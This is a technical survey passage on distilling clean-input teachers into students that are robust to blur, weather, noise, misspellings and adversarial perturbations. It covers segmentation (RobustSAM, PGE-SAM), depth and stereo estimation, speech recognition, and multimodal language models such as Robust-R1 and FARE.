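A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, while a segmentation model marks which pixels belong to an object and a depth model estimates the distance to the surface at each pixel. Training can apply the same distillation loss at every position, but small position errors matter more than in classification. For example, a mask shifted by ten pixels is wrong around the object's outline.

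Averaging can also do more harm. Suppose a dark patch in a night photograph is equally likely to be a car 10 metres away or empty road 40 metres away. The student that minimises squared error predicts 25 metres, where there is no surface in either case.

### RobustSAM

SAM takes an image and a prompt, usually a click on an object or a box around it. Its encoder turns the image into features. A decoder combines these with the prompt to produce mask features, with one vector for each position, and a single vector called the output token. A small network turns the output token into a classifier, which SAM applies at every position to get the mask.

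Chen, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *RobustSAM*, keep SAM's own weights frozen in the student as well as the teacher, much as Pathak and colleagues did with CLIP. Only a retrained output token and some added modules learn anything. A training step goes like this:

1. Run the original SAM on the clean image and keep its encoder features, mask features and output token.
2. Run the student on a damaged copy, using the same frozen weights and the retrained token.
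3. Pass the student's features and token through the added modules, which try to remove the effects of the damage.
4. Compare the results with the teacher's, and compare the student's mask with the correct one.
5. Update the added modules and the retrained token.

The feature module first rescales each feature channel within the image to a standard mean and spread, which removes uniform effects such as darkening. Because this can also remove useful detail, a parallel branch normalises over the whole batch, and the module learns how much weight to give each branch. It then uses a Fourier transform to split the features into waves, and adjusts the strength of each wave but not its position. This is roughly the reverse of an even blur, which weakens the fine waves in a photograph without moving them. The token's module is much simpler because the token contains less texture.

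Let $e$, $m$ and $t$ be the teacher's encoder features, mask features and token for the clean image, and $\hat e$, $\hat m$ and $\hat t$ the student's corrected versions. The loss has three terms:

$$\big(\lVert\hat e - e\rVert + \lVert\hat m - m\rVert\big) + \lambda_1\lVert\hat t - t\rVert + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{seg}}.$$

The segmentation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{seg}}$ measures how well the student's mask overlaps the correct one, with extra weight on difficult pixels. This loss requires correct masks, so RobustSAM can't train on unlabelled photographs, whereas Alexis and colleagues' student can.

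Chen and colleagues collected 43,000 images with masks from seven datasets. They made 15 damaged versions of each image, using snow, fog, rain, noise, blur, low light, compression and other alterations. With the originals, this gives 688,000 image-mask pairs, though they reserved four of the datasets for testing. One of the 15 alterations is elastic warping, which again misaligns the features unless the teacher's are warped too.

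Training took 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs, while the original SAM needed 256 GPUs. The trainable part takes up 403 MB, about a third of SAM's 1,250 MB, though Chen and colleagues call the added parameters marginal. These parameters barely slow the model, which processes 2.8 images per second instead of 2.9.

### Fine-tuning SAM instead

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune SAM on the damaged images. Chen and colleagues tried this with the whole model and with parts of it. They tested the results with click prompts on real driving scenes and low-light photographs, and with box prompts on artificially damaged images of everyday scenes from COCO. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the total area they cover together. Average precision (AP) is a standard score for finding and outlining objects. Higher scores are better on both measures.

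| Model | Real damage, clicks (IoU) | COCO, boxes (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, unmodified | 0.306 | 0.500 |
| SAM, all weights fine-tuned | 0.187 | 0.132 |
| SAM, decoder fine-tuned | 0.248 | 0.146 |
| SAM, output token fine-tuned | 0.319 | 0.485 |
| RobustSAM | 0.372 | 0.513 |

Fine-tuning all of SAM's weights made it much worse, even on the real degraded images that the fine-tuning was meant to help with. This looks like a severe case of the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues described. If the fine-tuned models were trained only with clicks, as RobustSAM was, they may also have lost the ability to use box prompts, which could help explain the collapse on COCO.

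On real images, RobustSAM improves on SAM by 0.066 with click prompts but only 0.015 with box prompts, from 0.881 to 0.896. A click on a car door could mean the door or the whole car, so some of the larger gain may come from selecting the intended object more often.

RobustSAM also outperforms SAM on clean images. On three datasets that it hadn't trained on, its IoU was 0.853 and SAM's was 0.830 with clean images, compared with 0.820 and 0.798 after the images were artificially damaged. RobustSAM's advantage was therefore slightly larger on clean images, and damage lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. Copying SAM's clean features can't make a student better than SAM on clean images, so this part of the gain probably comes from training on the correct masks.

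Extra training data doesn't fully explain RobustSAM's results, though. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned HQ-SAM, a version of SAM designed for more precise masks, on their own data, and it reached only 0.295 on the real images with clicks. Their ablation adds RobustSAM's modules one at a time, and each one helps, but it doesn't measure accuracy without the feature-matching losses. A plot shows that features group more by type of damage without those losses, which is weaker evidence that the losses help.

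### Restoring the image first

Another option is to restore the image first and then run the unmodified SAM on it. Chen and colleagues tested five restoration programs on the real damaged images. With clicks, the scores ranged from 0.304, slightly below SAM alone, to 0.329 with SwinIR. With boxes, four of the five programs made SAM slightly worse, and the fifth raised its score from 0.881 to 0.890.

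Chen and colleagues' explanation is that most restoration programs are optimised to make images look good to people, not to help SAM segment them. A program trained to minimise pixel errors gains little from preserving a faint edge between a grey coat and a grey wall, because the edge involves few pixels and little contrast, but a segmentation model may depend on that edge entirely. Where the program is uncertain, it also tends to output a smooth average, which can remove edges or leave artefacts that weren't in SAM's training data.

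Unfamiliar damage doesn't seem to be the restoration programs' main problem. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on their own pairs of clean and damaged images, and SwinIR's score rose only from 0.329 to 0.331. But the comparison still favours RobustSAM, because it also learned from correct masks. Training the restoration programs through SAM's segmentation loss would be a fairer test.

Segmentation can also help restoration. Some dehazing and deblurring programs use SAM's masks as a guide to the scene's structure. Replacing SAM with RobustSAM improved one dehazing program by 1.5 decibels and one deblurring program by 1.9 decibels.

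### Restoring only the object the user wants

In *PGE-SAM*, Nguyen, Mai and Le (2026) criticise RobustSAM for restoring features across the whole image when the user wants only one object. They also point out that people often correct SAM's first mask with more clicks, but RobustSAM is trained on only a single attempt.

Their method turns the user's clicks and boxes, together with the previous mask, into a map of where the object probably is. A small network uses this map to correct the features from SAM's frozen encoder, and repeats the correction after each new click. The feature loss covers only the object:

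$$\frac{\lVert(\hat f - f)\odot G\rVert_2}{\lVert G\rVert_1}.$$

Here $f$ and $\hat f$ are the clean and corrected features, and $G$ is 1 inside the correct mask and 0 elsewhere. The formula omits a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. The numerator grows with the square root of the object's area and the denominator with the area itself, so small objects get more weight. Training also includes a segmentation loss and updates SAM's decoder.

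The table shows IoU on heavily damaged photographs after five rounds of prompting. MoCE-IR is a recent program for restoring many kinds of damage.

| Method | ThinObject-5K | ECSSD | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 65.7% | 70.3% | 66.2% |
| MoCE-IR, then SAM | 67.8% | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| RobustSAM | 42.2% | 38.0% | 27.2% |
| PGE-SAM | 81.3% | 79.9% | 73.6% |

RobustSAM does far worse here than SAM, the model it was meant to improve. It also scores only 39.9% on undamaged COCO images, where SAM scores 79.8%, so image damage isn't the main reason. Its modules seem to have lost SAM's ability to use repeated corrections. Restoring the image before segmenting it helped somewhat with heavy damage but little or not at all with light damage.

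For a fairer comparison, Nguyen and colleagues retrained a small version of RobustSAM with repeated prompts, on the same medical images as a small version of their own model. This narrowed the gap considerably, with RobustSAM scoring 73.5% and their model 78.0% on heavily damaged images. The gap was slightly larger on clean images, at 75.7% against 80.6%, so the new design is better at segmentation in general and not specifically at handling damage.

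The map of the object's location accounts for most of the difference. Removing it lowered the score on heavily damaged images from 78.0% to 73.7%, while restricting the feature loss to the object added only 0.7 points in an earlier version of the model. The criticism of global restoration is therefore well supported as a reason for giving the network the object's location, but less so as a reason for restricting the loss to the object.

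These experiments also measure the contribution of feature matching, which Chen and colleagues' ablation leaves out. Without the feature loss, the small model scored 74.8%, so matching the clean features added 3.1 points. Doubling the weight of the loss lowered the score to 75.5%, so the best features for segmentation are evidently not the closest possible copies of the teacher's.

Feature matching did badly on its own. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only the correcting network, it scored 75.7% with a segmentation loss and 19.0% without one. But even a perfect copy of the underlying medical model's features would have done poorly, because that model scored only 34.5% on clean images with the same prompts. The feature loss also didn't constrain the background, so the decoder could have received almost any features there.

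PGE-SAM's gains over SAM on real images were modest. It raised IoU from 78.1% to 80.6% in low light, from 92.3% to 93.2% in bad weather, and from 77.5% to 79.4% on underwater debris.

### Learning depth at night from daytime images

The way many depth models are trained gives a particular reason to use a teacher trained on clear scenes. Laser scanners measure true distances, but they are expensive and cover only scattered points, so many models learn from ordinary video. The model estimates the depth of one frame and the camera's movement, then uses both to reconstruct that frame from its neighbours. If the reconstruction doesn't match the real frame, the estimates must be wrong.

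This training signal fails at night and in rain, when headlights, reflections and sensor noise change from frame to frame. The usual measure of error is absRel, the average error as a fraction of the true distance:

$$\mathrm{absRel} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|d_i - d_i^*|}{d_i^*},$$

where $d_i$ is the estimated depth of pixel $i$ and $d_i^*$ the true depth. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, a model called Monodepth2 had a night-time error of 0.283 after training on clear daytime video. Adding night and rain videos to the training set raised this to 2.333, which makes the estimates useless.

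One solution is to generate a night or rain version of each clear image. The distances are the same in both, so a teacher can estimate them from the clear image, and the student learns to reproduce those estimates from the generated one. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) introduced md4all, a method of this kind.

Foundation models also get worse at night. Depth Anything, a widely used depth model, had an error of 0.137 on clear nuScenes images, 0.167 in rain and 0.291 at night, according to *Diffusion Models for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024). Fine-tuning the model on weather images generated from simple daytime ones reduced these errors to 0.128, 0.139 and 0.191.

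### ACDepth

In *Always Clear Depth*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve both the generated images and the losses. Their method, ACDepth, uses a diffusion model that converts an image in one step, with a small set of added weights for each kind of weather. To keep the scene intact, they require that an image converted to night and back roughly match the original.

The main teacher is a small network trained on clear video, and the student has the same architecture. The loss has three parts:

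- **Depth.** The student's estimate for a clear or generated image should match the teacher's for the clear original.
- **Depth order.** Depth Anything V2 looks at pairs of points and determines which is farther away. The student loses more if it gets the order wrong. Half of this loss concentrates on areas where the student and main teacher disagree most.
- **Features.** The student's features for a generated image should match both the teacher's and its own for the clear original.

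Using Depth Anything V2 only for depth order makes sense because its raw outputs are relative. They can show that a tree is behind a car, but they don't give either distance in metres.

In the published formula for the depth loss, each pixel contributes $|t - s|/s$, where $t$ is the teacher's output and $s$ is the student's. If these outputs are distances, the loss penalises overestimates less than underestimates. For the dark patch that is equally likely to be a car at 10 metres or road at 40, the average loss is 1.5 if the student answers 10 and 0.375 if it answers 40. The ideal student would therefore always answer 40 and miss the car when there is one, which is the more dangerous mistake for a driver. Dividing by the teacher's output instead would avoid this.

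An ablation on nuScenes and RobotCar, a set of drives around Oxford, measured how much each part contributed. Lower is better.

| Training | nuScenes, clear | nuScenes, rain | nuScenes, night | RobotCar, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scenes only | 0.133 | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.391 |
| Depth distillation | 0.134 | 0.140 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Depth distillation and order | 0.133 | 0.141 | 0.188 | 0.122 |
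| All three losses | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.187 | 0.121 |

Plain distillation of depth produced about 98% of the total improvement at night on nuScenes and 99% on RobotCar. The other two losses helped mainly in rain, and only slightly. At night, plain distillation also had a slightly lower error than md4all, which scored 0.192 with the same student architecture. The more realistic images therefore probably explain most of ACDepth's small lead over md4all.

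### RoSe

*RoSe* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to stereo matching, which uses two cameras side by side. The network finds each object's disparity, the number of pixels it shifts between the two views. Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same pixel error causes a larger distance error for objects farther away. If a disparity of 50 pixels means 10 metres, then 10 pixels means 50 metres. Underestimating the disparity by three pixels changes the 10 metres to 10.6 and the 50 metres to 71.

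RoSe generates fog, rain and night versions of clear image pairs and trains in two stages. In the first stage, the network learns from both clear and generated pairs by reconstructing one view from the other. Two more losses push its features and disparities to match between the clear and generated versions. Training with only these two losses collapses.

In the second stage, a frozen copy of this network serves as the teacher and estimates disparities for clear image pairs. A new student learns to reproduce these disparities from a mixture of clear and generated pairs. The loss excludes any pixel where the teacher's estimates from the left and right views differ by more than one pixel, which removes many of the teacher's mistakes around hidden surfaces.

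On real images from the DrivingStereo dataset, RoSe had errors above three pixels on 1.88% of pixels in rain and 1.71% in fog, compared with 7.67% and 3.76% for the same network trained only on clear pairs. Its error rate on clear images was higher, at 1.60% compared with 1.31%. DrivingStereo has no night scenes, so Wang and colleagues generated some with the same program they had used for training. RoSe reduced the error rate from 12.9% to 3.14% on these generated scenes and from 9.35% to 5.48% on real night images from another dataset, which are a better test.

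Generated weather images don't help without suitable losses. When Wang and colleagues added them, two older methods that rely on reconstructing one view from the other got worse. For example, ChiTransformer's error rate in rain rose from 13.1% to 15.6%.

Most of RoSe's improvement came in the first stage, before the frozen teacher was involved. In rain, requiring features and disparities to agree reduced errors from 7.40% to 2.87%. Adding a module much like RobustSAM's reduced them to 2.30%, and distilling from the frozen teacher reduced them to 1.88%. The teacher can be good only because the first stage has already removed most of the errors.

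### DepthAnything-AC

Sun, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Anything at Any Condition*, start with a foundation model as both teacher and student. They fine-tune a small version of Depth Anything V2 on 540,000 unlabelled images, less than 1% of the number used to train the original series. They darken or blur the images, change their contrast or add artificial weather, and train with three equally weighted losses:

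- The student's prediction for the damaged image should match its own prediction for the clean one.
- Its prediction for the clean image should match that of the frozen original model.
- The distances between patches in its prediction for the damaged image should match those in the original model's prediction for the clean one.

In the third loss, the distance between two patches is $\sqrt{S_p^2 + S_d^2}$, where $S_p$ is how far apart they are in the picture and $S_d$ is the difference in their predicted depth. Neighbouring patches are therefore farther apart when an object's edge separates them than when they are on the same object. This is meant to keep outlines sharp when the damage has blurred them. The first two losses shift and rescale each prediction before comparing it, because the model predicts only relative depth.

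Unlike the usual setup, the first loss takes its target from a network that is still learning. Sun and colleagues compared this with using the frozen model's prediction as the target. On RobotCar at night, the error was 0.234 with the frozen model's prediction, 0.227 with the student's own and 0.233 with both. On nuScenes at night, the errors were 0.201, 0.198 and 0.200. These differences are small but consistent with RoSe, where much of the gain also came from training a network to match its own predictions. The final method still uses the frozen model to stop the student's predictions from becoming consistent but wrong.

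Fine-tuning didn't damage Depth Anything V2 as it had damaged SAM. Average errors on five general benchmarks stayed within 0.005 of the original model's. One likely reason is training the student to match the frozen model's predictions on clean images, which works like Mukhoti and colleagues' penalty against forgetting. Another likely reason is the learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the rate used for RobustSAM's modules. Freezing the student's weights is therefore apparently not the only way to preserve a foundation model's abilities.

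The improvements in bad conditions were also small. The DA-2K benchmark tests whether a model can tell which of two points in an image is closer to the camera. Sun and colleagues added artificial damage to its images and compared their model with the original.

| Test | Depth Anything V2 | DepthAnything-AC |
|---|---|---|
| DA-2K, undamaged (accuracy) | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| DA-2K, dark (accuracy) | 91.0% | 92.3% |
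| DA-2K, snow (accuracy) | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| DA-2K, blur (accuracy) | 86.2% | 88.0% |
| RobotCar, real night (absRel) | 0.239 | 0.227 |
| nuScenes, real night (absRel) | 0.200 | 0.198 |
| DrivingStereo, real rain (absRel) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| DrivingStereo, real fog (absRel) | 0.103 | 0.103 |

These absRel figures aren't comparable with ACDepth's, because relative predictions have to be rescaled before anyone can measure their error in metres.

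Sun and colleagues acknowledge the limited gains on the older benchmarks and attribute them to sparse, noisy, low-resolution measurements. This may be part of the reason, but the results could equally reflect the gap between artificial and real weather, since the damage added to DA-2K resembles the training damage, while the rain and fog in DrivingStereo are real. Telling these explanations apart would require accurate depth measurements in real bad weather.

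## Speech, text and multimodal language models

Speech researchers were training students on noisy copies of clean recordings before CLIP existed. Speech recognisers then contained an acoustic model, which estimates the probability of every speech sound in each short frame of a recording. Adding noise doesn't change the timing, so the frames of the clean and noisy recordings line up, as patches do between a sharp photograph and a blurred copy. The teacher's output for a clean frame is therefore a valid target for the student on the matching noisy frame.

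### Speech recognition with a clean teacher

In *Large-Scale Domain Adaptation via Teacher-Student Learning* (2017), Li, Seltzer and colleagues trained a teacher on 375 hours of transcribed requests to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant. The student started as a copy of the teacher. They then trained it on requests with added noise to match the teacher's probabilities for 5,976 speech sounds on the clean versions. The loss was KL divergence, which is equivalent to cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities when the teacher is frozen, as *Improving noise robustness of automatic speech recognition via parallel data* (2019) explains for the same setup. This loss requires no transcripts, so Li and colleagues could add thousands of hours of untranscribed speech.

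The table gives word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken.

| Training | Original recordings | With added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (375 hours, transcribed) | 15.62% | 18.80% |
| Same network, noisy recordings with transcripts | 16.58% | 17.34% |
| Student, 375 hours | 15.32% | 16.66% |
| Student, 3,400 hours | 15.17% | 16.11% |

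Noise caused extra errors in the teacher, and the student trained on more data avoided about 85% of them. This student also beat the teacher on the original recordings, partly because some of them were already noisy. Using the transcripts as a second target did not improve the results.

Unfamiliar noise was harder. On CHiME-3, a set of newspaper sentences read aloud in real noisy places, the teacher's error rate was 23.16%. The student trained on 375 hours was slightly worse at 23.67%, and the one trained on 3,400 hours reached 19.89%. Training on about 7,000 of CHiME-3's own sentences, with simulated noise, lowered the rate to 15.73%, and using all the available CHiME-3 data lowered it to 12.99%. The small set of matching data helped more than the much larger mismatched set, though the CHiME-3 sentences also matched the test in speaking style and microphone.

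*Adversarial Teacher-Student Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) supports the advice to include clean inputs. It trained a student on 9,137 pairs of clean and noisy CHiME-3 recordings, plus as many pairs in which both networks received the clean version. The student had an error rate of 6.99% on clean speech, compared with the teacher's 6.96%. Its error rate on noisy speech was 13.56%, slightly lower than the 13.88% of a student trained without the clean pairs.

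Li and colleagues also treated children's speech as a kind of degradation, which they simulated by shifting the frequencies of adult voices upwards. With a teacher trained only on men's speech, the student's error rate fell from 39.05% to 21.19% for girls but only from 34.16% to 31.89% for boys. With a teacher trained on some children's speech as well, the error rate fell from 18.38% to 16.65% for girls but rose from 22.98% to 29.20% for boys. The student trained only on altered adult voices, so nothing in the loss preserved what the teacher had learned about real boys' speech.

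### Does the student ignore the noise?

Newer speech models such as HuBERT learn from unlabelled recordings, and developers often distil them into smaller models. *What Actually Makes Correlation-Based SSL Distillation Noise-Robust?* (Ritter-Gutierrez, Chen and Chng, 2026) distils HuBERT, which has 95 million parameters, into a student with 23 million. The loss pushes the correlation between each student feature and the matching teacher feature, measured over a batch of recordings, towards 1.

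To see why this should suppress noise, suppose a teacher feature is $s + n_T$ and the student's is $s + n_S$, where $s$ comes from the speech and the two noise terms are independent. Their correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(n_S)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(n_T)}}.$$

The student cannot change the frozen teacher's noise, so it can raise the correlation $\rho$ only by reducing its own. If noise and speech contribute equally to the student's feature and the teacher receives clean speech, $\rho$ is 0.71, and it rises to 1 as the student's noise disappears.

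Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier to identify which of four kinds of noise a recording contained, using only the student's features. Chance accuracy was 25%. The classifier's accuracy was 96.9% for a student distilled without noise, 56.3% when only the student received noise, and 55.6% when the student and teacher received different noise. When both received the same noise, accuracy was 95.4%, because the student had copied the noise along with the speech. Copying noise does no harm on ordinary recordings, which may be why identical inputs worked best for Dinkel and colleagues.

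However, a student that hides the noise doesn't necessarily recognise more words. In this table, the teacher's and student's inputs contained independent noise, and the last row adds a loss that penalises duplication among the student's features.

| Loss | Noise identified | Word error, clean | Word error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 76.98% | 16.98% | 20.47% |
| Correlation with the teacher | 55.02% | 16.40% | 20.83% |
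| The same, plus less duplication | 55.55% | 15.35% | 18.18% |

Ritter-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that developers should rely on the correlation loss for robustness and on the second loss for general accuracy. However, the correlation loss alone didn't reduce word errors in noise. The second loss had the lowest word error rate, although its advantage over the correlation loss alone wasn't statistically significant. A student's features can apparently retain information about the noise without harm if the speech is still easy to decode from them. Compression also raises the error rate more than noise does here, since HuBERT's own error rate on clean speech is 7.84%.

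The method helped least with reverberation. Compared with ordinary distillation, the full loss made random noise 35 points harder to identify but reverberation only 8 points harder. An echo is a delayed copy of the speech, so it violates the formula's requirement of independence from $s$.

*RobustDistiller* (2023) found that cleaning a noisy recording with speech enhancement can make classification less accurate than using the recording directly, much as restoring images often failed to help SAM. The paper's distilled student, with 24 million parameters, matched or beat its larger teachers at keyword spotting in both clean and noisy conditions.

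### Questions about noisy recordings

Audio language models answer questions about recordings. *EchoDistill* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) starts with two copies of such a model, a student and a frozen teacher. The student receives a noisy recording and generates several answers. The teacher receives the clean version and, for each token (a word or part of one) in the student's answers, gives probabilities based on the tokens before it. The student is trained to match these probabilities. Training also rewards correct answers, and gives only those answers a bonus for agreeing with the teacher.

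With noise ten times as powerful as the original sound, the method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy recordings reached 60.3%, and distillation without the reward reached 61.2%. The method also raised accuracy on clean recordings by a point, to 77.6%. Two other models gained only 0.2 and 0.9 points on average.

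A control experiment raises doubts about even this gain. On 1,200 of the questions, training raised Qwen's accuracy from 57.3% to 63.3%. When Luo and colleagues replaced the recordings with silence, accuracy still rose from 55.0% to 59.3%. More than two-thirds of the improvement remained without the audio, so much of it probably came from better guessing from the question and answer choices.

The benefit also depended on the kind and amount of damage. It shrank from 6 points in the heaviest noise to almost nothing when the sound was about three times as powerful as the noise, and in still lighter noise accuracy fell by 1.25 points. Across 15 other distortions, including echoes, clipping and compression, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points. As with HuBERT's student, what the model learned from added noise didn't carry over to other kinds of damage.

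### Misspelt text

Written text is harder to align than speech or images. A language model might encode "tomorrow" as one token and "tmrw" as three, so after the first misspelling the student's tokens no longer line up with the teacher's. Matching them by position would fail for the same reason as matching patches from shifted crops. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem because the damage is in the recording and both networks receive the same written answer, so its tokens line up.

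When the text is damaged, the simplest solution is to compare a single vector for the whole sentence. The 2024 sentence encoder RoLASER, for example, is trained to bring its vector for a misspelt or informal sentence closer to the vector for the standard version.

Most typing errors should do the student little harm, because the rest of the sentence makes the intended word obvious. The exceptions are errors that produce another plausible sentence. "The meeting is now on Friday" may be what the writer meant, or it may be a typo for "The meeting is not on Friday". The best student then outputs a vector between the teacher's vectors for the two sentences.

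### Damaging features instead of pixels

Multimodal language models answer questions about images. In models such as LLaVA, a frozen vision encoder turns the image into patch features, and a small network called a projector translates these into vectors that the language model can read. Training normally judges only the written answer, so it shapes the model's internal picture of the image indirectly. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, add a more direct target:

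1. Run the frozen encoder on the clean image and keep its patch features as targets.
2. Translate the features with the projector, then add noise to 10% of the resulting vectors and replace another 2% with a learned placeholder.
3. Run the language model on the damaged vectors and the question.
4. Halfway through the language model, use a small decoder to predict the original features of the damaged patches.

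Noise is added mostly to prominent patches, while placeholders mostly replace less important ones. A language model reads patches in order and can't use later ones to fill in an earlier gap, so hiding the main object completely would make the task too hard.

If $C$ is the set of damaged patches, $y_i$ the encoder's feature for patch $i$ and $\hat y_i$ the prediction, the main visual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\left\lVert \frac{\hat y_i}{\lVert\hat y_i\rVert} - \frac{y_i}{\lVert y_i\rVert}\right\rVert^2.$$

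Parikh and colleagues add a relational loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rel}}$, and a contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}$, both computed over the damaged patches of a single image. The total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + 0.025\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rel}} + 0.025\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}.$$

After training, the developer removes the decoder, so the model runs as fast as before.

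Parikh and colleagues tested three models on 18 benchmarks with ordinary images. Adding the visual losses to training raised the three models' scores on 15, 18 and 17 of these benchmarks. The researchers also damaged the images of 11 benchmarks with noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and adding the visual losses raised scores on all 11. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL, one of the three models.

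| Benchmark | Clean: ordinary training | Clean: latent denoising | Severe blur: ordinary training | Severe blur: latent denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 60.2 | 64.6 | 51.1 | 57.9 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 82.2 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 81.8 | 83.7 | 33.9 | 35.9 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.0 | 85.4 | 22.7 | 24.6 |

Except on GQA, the gain under blur is about the same as the gain on clean images, so the method improves the model in general without making it much more resistant to image damage. The pattern is similar for severe noise, which lowered scores on the ten benchmarks scored out of 100 by an average of 26.8 points for the ordinary model and 25.7 for the model trained with the method.

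This is expected, because the training damage occurs after the frozen encoder, while a photograph is already blurred when it enters the encoder. If the encoder's features no longer distinguish the letters on a sign, the language model has little information for reading them. The training damage is also mild, since most patches are untouched and a noisy vector keeps at least 85% of its original strength.

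The three visual losses seem to work only in combination. In a smaller experiment on clean images, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ alone beat ordinary training on 6 of 17 scores and did worse on 10. Adding only one of the other two losses didn't help. All three together improved 16 of the 17 scores. Alexis and colleagues, by contrast, got most of their benefit from plain squared error. Parikh and colleagues may have tuned the loss weights for the full combination, which would put the partial versions at a disadvantage.

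### Explaining the damage or redrawing the image

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robust-R1* against relying on the vision encoder for robustness. They say that aligning its features does not explain how damage to the image affected the answer, and does not account for how errors spread from the encoder to the language model. They keep the encoder frozen and train the language model to write out its reasoning. The model names the types of damage and their severity, describes their effect, works out what the clean image would show, and then answers.

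Training starts with written examples, then rewards the model for identifying the damage correctly. As published, the reward compares every damage type the model lists with every type actually present, adding at most 1 for each match and subtracting 1 for each mismatch. If an image has three types of damage, a perfect list produces three matches and six mismatches, for a total of −3. Naming only one type correctly scores −1. Unless the code differs from the formula, the model scores higher by leaving out types that are present.

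In a follow-up, *Robust-U1*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a written description can't restore lost visual detail. They train BAGEL, a model that both understands and generates images, to draw a restored version of the damaged image. The model then answers from both versions. The table compares each method with the model it started from. R-Bench tests question answering and captioning on realistically damaged images, with a maximum score of 1, and MMMB is a general visual benchmark.

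| Model | R-Bench | MMMB, clean | MMMB, heavy damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.485 | 80.60% | 74.50% |
| Robust-R1 | 0.502 | 81.41% | 75.35% |
| BAGEL | 0.577 | 81.92% | 78.48% |
| Robust-U1 | 0.740 | 84.75% | 83.18% |

Robust-R1's improvement is small, and heavy damage lowers its MMMB score about as much as it lowers the original model's. Robust-U1 does much better, losing only 1.6 points compared with BAGEL's 3.4. However, captions account for about 70% of its gain on R-Bench, and they improve slightly more under light damage than under heavy. Some of that gain may come from learning to write captions closer to the reference answers.

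Neither set of results shows that feature alignment is the weaker approach, because the aligned models in both comparisons use adversarially trained encoders and were already far behind on undamaged images. Robust CLIP, for example, scores 58.83% on clean MMMB images. A fair test would distil a clean teacher's features into the encoder of the same base model. Robust-U1 also uses a form of feature matching, since one of its two training rewards is higher when a frozen CLIP model produces similar features for the restored image and the clean original. Without that reward, its R-Bench score falls from 0.740 to 0.724.

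The objection about transparency is stronger. A distilled student doesn't show its user what it has inferred from a blurred image, whereas the user can at least inspect a restored image. But an explanation can be plausible and wrong. In one example, Robust-R1 listed compression and darkness, reasoned about their effects, and concluded that a car turning left was going straight.

A restored image can mislead too, because it contains no information about the scene beyond what the damaged image and the model's training provide. A student would output an average of the possibilities, but an image generator may pick one and draw it sharply. Tang and colleagues give the example of an unreadable number plate that becomes a clear but invented number. In 4.1% of their cases, the answer was correct with the clean original but wrong with the restored image. Restoration is also slow. Robust-U1 takes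 55 seconds to answer a question, or about 25 seconds if it restores only the images it detects as damaged, compared with 1.8 seconds for a standard model.

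## Adversarial perturbations as the degradation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to alter a particular model's response as much as possible. Unlike blur, noise or missing pixels, it depends on the model that receives the image. A student can learn to withstand such perturbations in the usual setup, where a frozen teacher sees the clean image. At every step, the training procedure searches for the perturbation that moves the student's features farthest from the teacher's clean features, rather than picking one at random, and the student then trains on the perturbed image.

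### Why random noise isn't enough

The usual limit applies to each colour value of each pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 lets each value change by up to 4. Schlarmann and colleagues call changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, but think a user paying close attention could notice changes of 4/255.

Random changes this small have almost no effect because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a network computes a score by adding up the 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image, with weights that all have size $w$ but different signs. Moving each value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random typically changes the score by $\varepsilon w\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\,\varepsilon w$. Moving each value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score changes it by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon w$, 388 times as much. Real networks aren't linear, but many tiny changes can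 add up in them in much the same way. A student trained on random noise will hardly ever see such a combination.

Small perturbations also remove very little information. Two photographs of different birds differ by far more than 8/255 at many pixels, so no image lies within 4/255 of both. The averaging that limits a student on blurred images therefore hardly matters here. In principle, a student could reproduce the teacher's clean features almost exactly, but it is hard to learn a function that does so for every small perturbation at once.

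### FARE

FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' method, starts with a copy of CLIP's vision encoder as the student and keeps the original as the frozen teacher. Its loss is

$$\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\lVert f_\theta(z) - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $z$ the perturbed one, $f_\theta$ the student and $f_\phi$ the teacher. The condition under the maximum means that no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. A training step goes like this:

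1. Run the original CLIP on the clean image and keep its feature vector.
2. Alter the image in ten small steps, each meant to push the student's features farther from that vector, and trim any change that exceeds the radius.
3. Run the student on the altered image and adjust its weights to bring its features back towards the vector.

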